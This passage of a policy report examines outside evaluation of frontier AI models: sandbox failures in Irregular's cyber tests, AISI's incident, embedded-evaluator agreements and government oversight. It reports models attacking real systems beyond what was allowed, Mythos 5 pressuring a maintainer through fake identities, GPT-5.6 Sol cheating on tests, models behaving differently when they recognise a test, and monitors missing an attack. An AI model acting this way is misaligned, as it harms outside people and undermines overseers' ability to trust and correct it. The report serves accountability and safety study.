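Irregular built the environment and was best placed to test it. Anthropic could have asked for proof or run its own test, and it acknowledged that carefully validating all internet access before the evaluations would have helped. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment, which meant trusting Irregular's setup. Irregular may have assumed that a customer who needed a sealed environment would specify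 one and confirm that it had got it, but that is conjecture. Neither company has published the contract or the setup instructions, or said whether anyone tried to open an outside connection from a test machine before the runs began.

**Telling the model the truth.** Anthropic described the prompt as its own, so it was responsible for the false statement that there was no internet access, though it presumably relied on Irregular for the facts. Irregular chose the fictional company's name and says the model's instructions included that name and the addresses where the model should find its target. Irregular's staff could have corrected the error if they read the whole prompt and knew about the internet connection, but neither company says whether they did. Better information might have prevented some of the harm. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that nobody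 had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when given unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

Anthropic wrote that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It had spent months improving the monitoring of its models, but admitted in August that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

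This admission is the best published sign of deference, because Anthropic's monitoring was weakest where another company was running the test. Another plausible reason for the weakness is that much of the monitoring was meant to protect Anthropic's own systems, and the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to them. Irregular has explained why the logs are hard to monitor, but has not said how much of them it read or whether it expected its customers to read them.

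Neither company has reported that a person intervened in any of the seven runs, which each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The research model stopped by itself in one run, but when Anthropic replayed that run from various points, the model usually kept attacking. After the incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. That suggests its earlier agreements were inadequate, but doesn't prove that they failed to assign these duties.

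### Error, haste, rare events or deference?

Ordinary error can explain much of what happened. Irregular was responsible for checking the company name and normally did so, but this time it missed the match. Anthropic also found isolation mistakes in its internal tests, which involved no outside partner, so engineers evidently leave connections open by accident even when they aren't relying on someone else to check. Some models used these faults but did not compromise any outside system.

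It is harder to explain why the fault lasted. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents was in January, and models from two other developers also reached the internet. Irregular could have repeated the fault by copying one faulty template from exercise to exercise, but each new evaluation gave it and its customer another chance to test the connection. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that preventing internet access is a matter of "basic control measures".

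Time pressure probably contributed. A 34-hour run takes up about half of even a 72-hour turnaround, so there may have been little time to read the transcript before the results were due. Time pressure is a weaker excuse for not testing the connection, which should take far less time than reading thousands of transcripts. The Indian Express reports that Irregular's tests run over days or weeks, so not every evaluation was equally rushed. A tight deadline for one test also doesn't explain why nobody examined the old logs during the months between tests.

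The events were also rare, occurring in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A random 1 per cent sample of those transcripts would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six. For an even chance, Anthropic would have had to read about 11 per cent, or more than 15,000 transcripts. These tests are also supposed to produce attacks, so an alarm that reacts to attacks goes off constantly. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation.

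But Anthropic found three incidents within about a day of starting to look for them. It already had the transcripts and the tools but had lacked a reason to search. The open connection was also probably much more common than the attacks. If every run of an exercise had the same network settings, a single test would have revealed the fault, whether or not any model had used the connection. Rarity therefore better explains why people missed the break-ins than why they missed the open connection.

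Deference would explain why the connection went untested and why Anthropic monitored outside evaluations only lightly. It could also have affected several developers at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the case as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. Each developer may have felt reassured that a specialist with other leading customers was running the tests. But the companies have published no statement or message in which anyone says they skipped a check because they thought another party had done it. The many checks Anthropic has added since July don't show that deference was the cause, because a company would add checks after a serious incident whatever the cause.

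Better evidence could separate the explanations:

- If Anthropic tested the isolation of its own environments before each evaluation but didn't test Irregular's, that would point to deference. If it tested neither, ordinary neglect would be more likely.
- Emails or setup documents might show that each company thought the other was responsible for the network. They might instead show that Irregular had accepted the duty and made a mistake.
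- If staff skipped the connection test only when deadlines were short, time pressure would be the better explanation.
- If a reviewer opened one of the seven transcripts and saw nothing wrong, the difficulty of recognising a real attack would matter more than the choice of whom to trust.

Some of this evidence may no longer exist. A commentary in SC Media recommends that testers keep a dated record of the network settings for every run, because reconstructing them later can be slow or impossible. It also notes that most contracts require a tester to report only incidents in the customer's own tests. A tester that finds a fault during one customer's test may therefore have no contractual duty to warn its other customers.

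METR is in a good position to find out. Its agreement with Anthropic lets it see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November 2026. Its 5 November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research was separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), was also separate, and it was based only on a risk report that Anthropic had written.

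### The British institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, between 25 and 28 July, in a test that it designed and ran itself. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise with seven models. AISI gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

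In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

AISI held all four duties and had opened the network itself, so it couldn't have assumed that a partner had sealed it. It still made mistakes. According to OpenAI, the instructions told the models which networks they were allowed to attack, but not how they could and could not use the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the model to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. AISI had no system dedicated to monitoring runs as they happened. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and was too slow to reconsider.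 Incidents like these can therefore happen without any confusion between organisations, which makes ordinary error a more credible explanation of the Irregular case too.

AISI did rely on the developers in one respect. It partly counted on their alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, to keep the models within bounds. AISI explained that explicit instructions about using the internet had not previously seemed necessary for models with this training. Anthropic has since said that its own pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the Irregular tests.

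The institute discovered its problem much faster. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the model's activity within minutes, and the institute stopped all the runs within about an hour. It probably helped that one organisation received the alarm, understood the test and had the power to end it. But the institute's problem was also easier to detect, because about 8 per cent of its runs went wrong, including 9 of the 43 with Mythos 5, and the suspicious data went through a service for hiding the origin of internet traffic. We can't tell how much of the difference in speed came from having a single organisation in charge.

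Later experiments indicate that telling the model the truth at the start could have prevented many attacks, but that once an attack had begun, somebody else usually had to stop it. On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI published further analyses of the incident. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run with a warning inserted into the model's notes that its actions could harm real people. When the warning came before the attack, the share of replays in which the model attacked fell from 83 to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

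AISI also plans to have METR review the incident independently, although in August the two were still working out what the review would cover. AISI was unusually candid about its mistakes in its own analysis, but it had also designed and run the test, so an outsider may notice assumptions that its staff share.

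## What do outside evaluators examine, and what do they leave out?

An outside evaluation usually covers one version of a model, a few agreed dangers and a limited period. It can reveal a lot about what the model can do, but little about how the developer uses, monitors and protects it. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let some evaluators work inside their companies, where they could examine more. How much more they can examine depends on their agreements, which differ sharply.

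### The usual evaluation

Evaluators typically test a model remotely, by sending it tasks and scoring the results. Since the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI has supported such tests on early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. It asks outside teams to use their own methods and reach a conclusion about "a particular frontier capability". For GPT-5, the capabilities tested included working alone on long tasks, deception, evading oversight, planning laboratory work and hacking.

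If a model completes a task, the evaluator knows that it can. A failure is harder to interpret, because better instructions or tools might have helped it succeed. In 2025, METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 model and expected that more effort to draw out the model's abilities would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR's scores were therefore closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. METR added that testing abilities before release was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

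A model's behaviour can also make a measurement unreliable. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model cheated so often on METR's software tasks in 2026 that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considered none of the figures reliable but still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

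Even a perfect remote test would leave an evaluator unable to tell:

- how the developer's own staff and AI agents use the model, or a more capable one that it hasn't released;
- whether the developer's monitoring would notice if the model misbehaved;
- whether an intruder could steal the model;
- how the model will behave after an update or with new tools.

Evaluators also cannot assume that a model behaves in use as it does in a test. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that developers rely on evaluations as proxies because nobody can put a model in every possible environment. A model may recognise a test and change its behaviour to suit what it thinks the evaluator wants. OpenAI found that models that tended to reason about the test itself heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so a test can exaggerate a danger as well as hide it.

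Some evaluations examine the company as well as a single model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal model and told it how the company used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a developer was about to release anything. This approach addresses the first two questions on the list. However, METR depended on the developers for much of the information and needed their approval to disclose non-public facts.

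### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions of outside assessment. They provide very different kinds of assurance.

In confirmation, an outside evaluator examines the developer's own work. It may rerun the developer's tests, assess whether they measure what the developer claims, or judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The Forum acknowledges that each approach has limits. Rerunning a test may require a nearly identical model and complete documentation, which are often difficult to get. Reviewers who only study the method can't catch errors that appear when the test is run. Reviewers who read a safety argument learn how the developer designed its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

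METR has carried out several confirmatory reviews for Anthropic. For its review of a pilot risk report, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In May 2026 it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report that covered the danger of AI automating AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, questions and framing.

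Anthropic's argument rested substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and the full survey. METR wrote in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. METR had seen some of it through other work with the company.

A robustness assessment tests the same safety claim by a different method. The outside evaluator might design its own tests or try to break through the model's safeguards as a criminal would, so it may not share the developer's blind spots.

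Supplementation means the outsider provides skills or staff that the developer lacks. The Forum says this is less about evaluating safety claims than about designing a specialised assessment or adding capacity during busy periods. If the outsider runs the only test for a particular danger, the model has been checked for that danger only once, even though two organisations took part.

Developers can truthfully describe all three as third-party assessment, whatever the assessor concluded. For example, Anthropic could truthfully say that METR had reviewed its February report, even though METR had found the argument inadequate.

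### From a narrow result to a general assurance

Readers can take broad reassurance from a limited finding even if nobody lies. An evaluator reports what it found and lists what it could not examine. The developer summarizes this in one sentence of its own report, saying that independent experts tested the model. People who don't read the evaluator's report may assume that experts checked the whole model and were satisfied. Some of these people are officials and other evaluators, who may drop a test as a result.

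OpenAI's o3 model illustrates the middle step. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys developers about their safety practices, asked OpenAI which organisations had tested the model before release and which dangers each had covered. OpenAI replied that it had worked with the American and British government institutes and with private evaluators including METR and Apollo Research "to add an additional layer of validation for key risks". METR reported that its measurement was hurried and had probably understated the model's abilities. "Validation" overstates what METR described, though OpenAI claimed it only for "key risks" and referred readers to the o3 system card, the technical report published with the model, for the evaluators' findings.

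The gap was more serious with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026 with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from getting help with cyberattacks. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own campaigns with outside testers confirmed the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. The institute could not run the tests needed to check that version.

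OpenAI's statement may be accurate, but blocking every jailbreak that testers have verified is easier than withstanding new attempts to find one, and the British institute had spent its six hours on such an attempt. Someone who knew only that the institute had tested the safeguards and that OpenAI had then fixed them would reasonably assume that the institute had approved the fix.

Other statements stayed within the limits of what the evaluators had examined. OpenAI's description of its GPT-5 testing presents each outside evaluation as a judgement about a particular ability and names the subjects covered. METR praised OpenAI for catching GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating through internal monitoring and sharing it openly, although the disclosure made the model look worse. When OpenAI announced a new METR assessment in November 2026, it stated in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive than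 what METR outlines in their alignment assessment proposal". The footnote gave readers the information they needed, although Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes it as an embarrassing admission. Displaying it more prominently would have helped.

These examples show what developers wrote, but not how many readers drew the wrong conclusion or whether any overseer skipped a test because of it.

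### Anthropic's three tiers

Embedded assessment places outsiders inside a developer so they can investigate internal use and monitoring directly. OpenAI tried a version of this between 21 July and 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's internal monitoring. The two researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff.

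The embedded evaluators found several weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Their review applied to the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked. OpenAI later said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

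Anthropic announced a more ambitious scheme on 15 October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the company's four conditions for a good outside evaluator. The evaluator should have the expertise to notice when a test is failing, for example because a model is pretending to be well behaved. It should also be financially and operationally independent, have access to information about training and safeguards as well as to the model, and be free to publish what it observes.

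Anthropic has divided its evaluators into three tiers, which meet the last two conditions to different degrees. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after this review. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge these in public.

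METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

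Anthropic had initially sought different terms. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Information that is valuable to a competitor can also be essential for judging a danger, so each redaction may remove part of the evidence for a finding. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR has promised that its report will describe its scope, access and other limitations.

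### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It described the agreements as a first phase focused on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. Ordinary testing leaves out these subjects, among others.

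Apollo has the most elaborate brief. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims they will examine: that OpenAI's training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that if a model did reason about it, somebody could detect the reasoning. The third claim in particular would be almost impossible to check from outside, because only OpenAI holds the relevant records.

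UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo has access only to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

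METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and especially for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, using the access the two organisations have agreed. They have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

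Transluce published the terms of its review in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December it will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. It will have access to selected tests, safety case documents, many past transcripts and a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read the models' raw reasoning. It may ask for more access, and it intends to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

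The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, which are the models outsiders most need special access to examine. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority at OpenAI should see them. But the public, and any other evaluator or regulator that reads only the public version, won't learn what Transluce found in those models.

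Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will analyse models during training and help OpenAI correct faults. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

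In the Forum's terminology, Transluce is mainly doing confirmation, METR robustness, and Goodfire supplementation, while Apollo combines confirmation and robustness. They therefore shouldn't be counted as four independent checks of the same thing. The table compares the terms of the agreements, with a dash for any term that press coverage left out.

| Arrangement | Scope | Length | Access to staff | Redaction and publication |
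|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | – | – | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | – | – | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | Anthropic's models, risks, incidents and practices | – | Employees may speak to METR as to a colleague, except on excluded subjects | No veto; narrow redactions, on which METR can comment |
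| OpenAI and Apollo | Four claims about covert subversion | Four months | Employees chosen by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not a finding because it is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring to follow | – | – | METR can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks | Researchers approved by OpenAI, according to Mother Jones | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
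| OpenAI and Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | – | – | Some findings public; written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Critics reacted to the OpenAI agreements within a day. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said employees help an evaluator find its blind spots. None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If someone not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

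Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that the company set different terms for each assessor and had the final say over much of what they could investigate. It compared this with METR's October proposal, in which evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Transluce agrees with the critics about the facts and says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

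OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It described the access it was giving as deep, and said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, which offers some support for this defence.

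The lack of a standard is a weak excuse for falling short of Altman's promise. The obvious benchmark for "employee-like access" is what OpenAI's own employees can see, and Anthropic had published much broader terms a month earlier. At least a partial standard also exists, as Transluce will report its working conditions using AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. A better reason for OpenAI to start small is that a six-week pilot can expose practical problems before six months of work depend on the arrangements. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the agreements, calling them valuable and the partners credible, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment.

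### The dismissed researchers

The argument about access to employees became more heated because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

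Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a public letter, the three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators.

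OpenAI disputed this account. In a 9 October statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that the company was finalising its contracts with outside assessors. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons.

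Without the details, outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI used the rule as a pretext. The effect on evaluators could be similar either way. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may, to be safe, tell evaluators only what they have to. Evaluators would then rely more on documents the company selects, and might never hear about a problem that no document mentions. Anthropic's policy names the forbidden subjects and leaves the rest open, which makes it easier for employees to judge what is safe to share.

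### The case for narrow questions

There are good reasons to keep an evaluation narrow. An evaluator with special expertise will usually do better work on a defined question than on a general request to decide whether a company is safe. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), for example, acknowledges that cybersecurity specialists at CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The Forum also argues that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. Narrow assignments require less confidential information, so developers may agree to more of them and make fewer redactions.

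Evaluators with broad access may miss things because they have more material than they can review. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team at Anthropic to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents and still leave some unread. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. An evaluator with access to everything may find it harder to know what it missed than one with a narrow assignment, which can say exactly where its work stopped.

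Defenders of narrow scope can also argue, correctly, that a declared limit misleads nobody who reads it, but many people will see only the developer's summary. Evaluators can reduce this problem by putting their exclusions in the same paragraph as their main result and asking the developer to quote both. Transluce's plan to publish the requests OpenAI refused would be even more useful, because readers could tell which questions the evaluator chose not to ask and which it could not investigate.

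Stating the limits of an evaluation also doesn't ensure that anyone examines the remaining dangers. None of OpenAI's four agreements is mainly about whether a customer could use a model to make a biological weapon or whether an intruder could steal the model. Each evaluator would have to ask OpenAI whether the company's own staff, a government institute or another contractor is covering those questions.

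## How far do governments rely on what developers and evaluators tell them?

Governments learn most of what they know about advanced AI models from the companies that build them. The European Commission has had the power to test models itself since August 2026, but it began by sending developers questions. American states with AI safety laws collect documents and can seek fines. The British and American institutes test models but can't stop a release. Relying on developers can be a sensible way to save scarce public expertise, provided governments check some of what developers tell them.

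### What European law asks developers to show

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI models in the EU to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

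A developer that signs the Code writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses the model against them and decides whether to go ahead. It then explains the decision in a Model Report. The report must include the conditions under which the developer's reasoning would no longer hold, and all the test results that matter for understanding the risks. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, must have access to the report by the time the model goes on sale. Only national security law can justify redactions. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can provide an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The Office therefore doesn't license models, and it may read the full case for a model's safety after customers have started using it.

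Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires the developer to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The developer may not store or analyse the outsiders' test runs without their permission.

There are two exceptions. The first applies when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur and know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The second applies when the developer searches early for a qualified evaluator, for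 example through a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint one. The developer must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer makes the initial judgement about whether an exception applies. Its reference model can have gone on sale before the Code's publication in July 2025, and it is possible that no outsider has ever examined that model for the risk in question. If the new model is clearly more capable, its higher scores rule this exception out. The exception matters more for smaller models, or when both models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. The developer must justify either exception in its Model Report, so the AI Office can at least see the argument and question it.

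Several parts of the Code would make deference easier to spot. The developer must attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain whether and how their work influenced its decision. It must do the same for input from governments. It must also update its assessment before releasing a deliberate change, such as a new tool, that materially undermines its earlier reasoning. In the invented release described earlier, this rule should have made the developer consider the note-keeping feature and the biology tests together, but only if someone at the company had recognised that the feature mattered.

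The Code also divides duties within the developer. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. Under the Code, the executive who monitors risk management should not also run research or product development. Dividing duties this way makes it harder for two departments to each leave a danger to the other, but it doesn't settle which dangers the developer may leave to a government institute.

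It is less clear how much the Office will defer to developers because they have signed the Code. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a developer that follows the Code complies with the Act. But the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Office could sensibly ask signatories fewer questions about paperwork, but it can't tell from a signature whether a particular test was any good.

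Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the problem is more basic than access. Developers still partly decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and she says nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. That last claim is somewhat overstated for signatories, who must justify their criteria and describe how they decided to proceed. But she is right that an authority can verify every number in a report and still be accepting the developer's choice of what to measure. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would let outsiders compare them between companies.

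### The American rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must say how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

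SB 53 also explicitly lets California rely on the federal government. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as California's, and developers can then comply by meeting that standard. This is delegation rather than deference, because the Office has to compare the two standards first. It could become deference if federal officials stopped enforcing their standard and nobody in California noticed.

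Illinois goes further in SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Compliance is a narrower question than whether the models are safe. An auditor could correctly find that a developer published a framework and followed it, even if the framework omitted an important danger.

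New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report on them each year. That office could eventually examine the evidence for itself, but it won't necessarily test models.

Two Californian bills, as drafted in 2025, would have regulated outside evaluators of AI without having officials repeat the technical work. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state license private bodies to certify developers. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before doing any audit required by state law.

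The White House Accord is legally the weakest of these arrangements because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The table compares the arrangements, with a dash where the quoted provisions of the Illinois act leave a point open.

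| Arrangement | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it | Who receives it | Who can stop or penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developer and, unless an exception applies, outside evaluators | Outside evaluators; the AI Office if it chooses | AI Office | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and fine its provider |
| California SB 53 | Developer | No outside check required | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation but can't block a release under this law |
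| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Independent auditor, yearly, for compliance only | Public receives the framework | – |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | No outside audit required; a state office assesses developers | Public; the state | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| California SB 813 (2025 draft) | Developer seeking certification | Private body licensed by the state | The private body | The private body could withdraw certification |
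| California AB 1405 (2025 draft) | Auditor | The state enrols auditors but doesn't repeat audits | The audited company | No power over models; the public could report misconduct by auditors |
| White House Accord | Company | External auditor | Board committee | Nobody, by law |

### Has the Commission tested anything itself?

On paper, the Commission has the strongest powers of any authority in the table. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models for evaluation, according to the law firm site WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the limit for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says that the AI Office can also commission independent evaluations with access to a model's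 source code. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that refusing a request for information is itself punishable.

The Office used the first of these powers within weeks. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents model providers in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed this first use in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the companies. Cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients.

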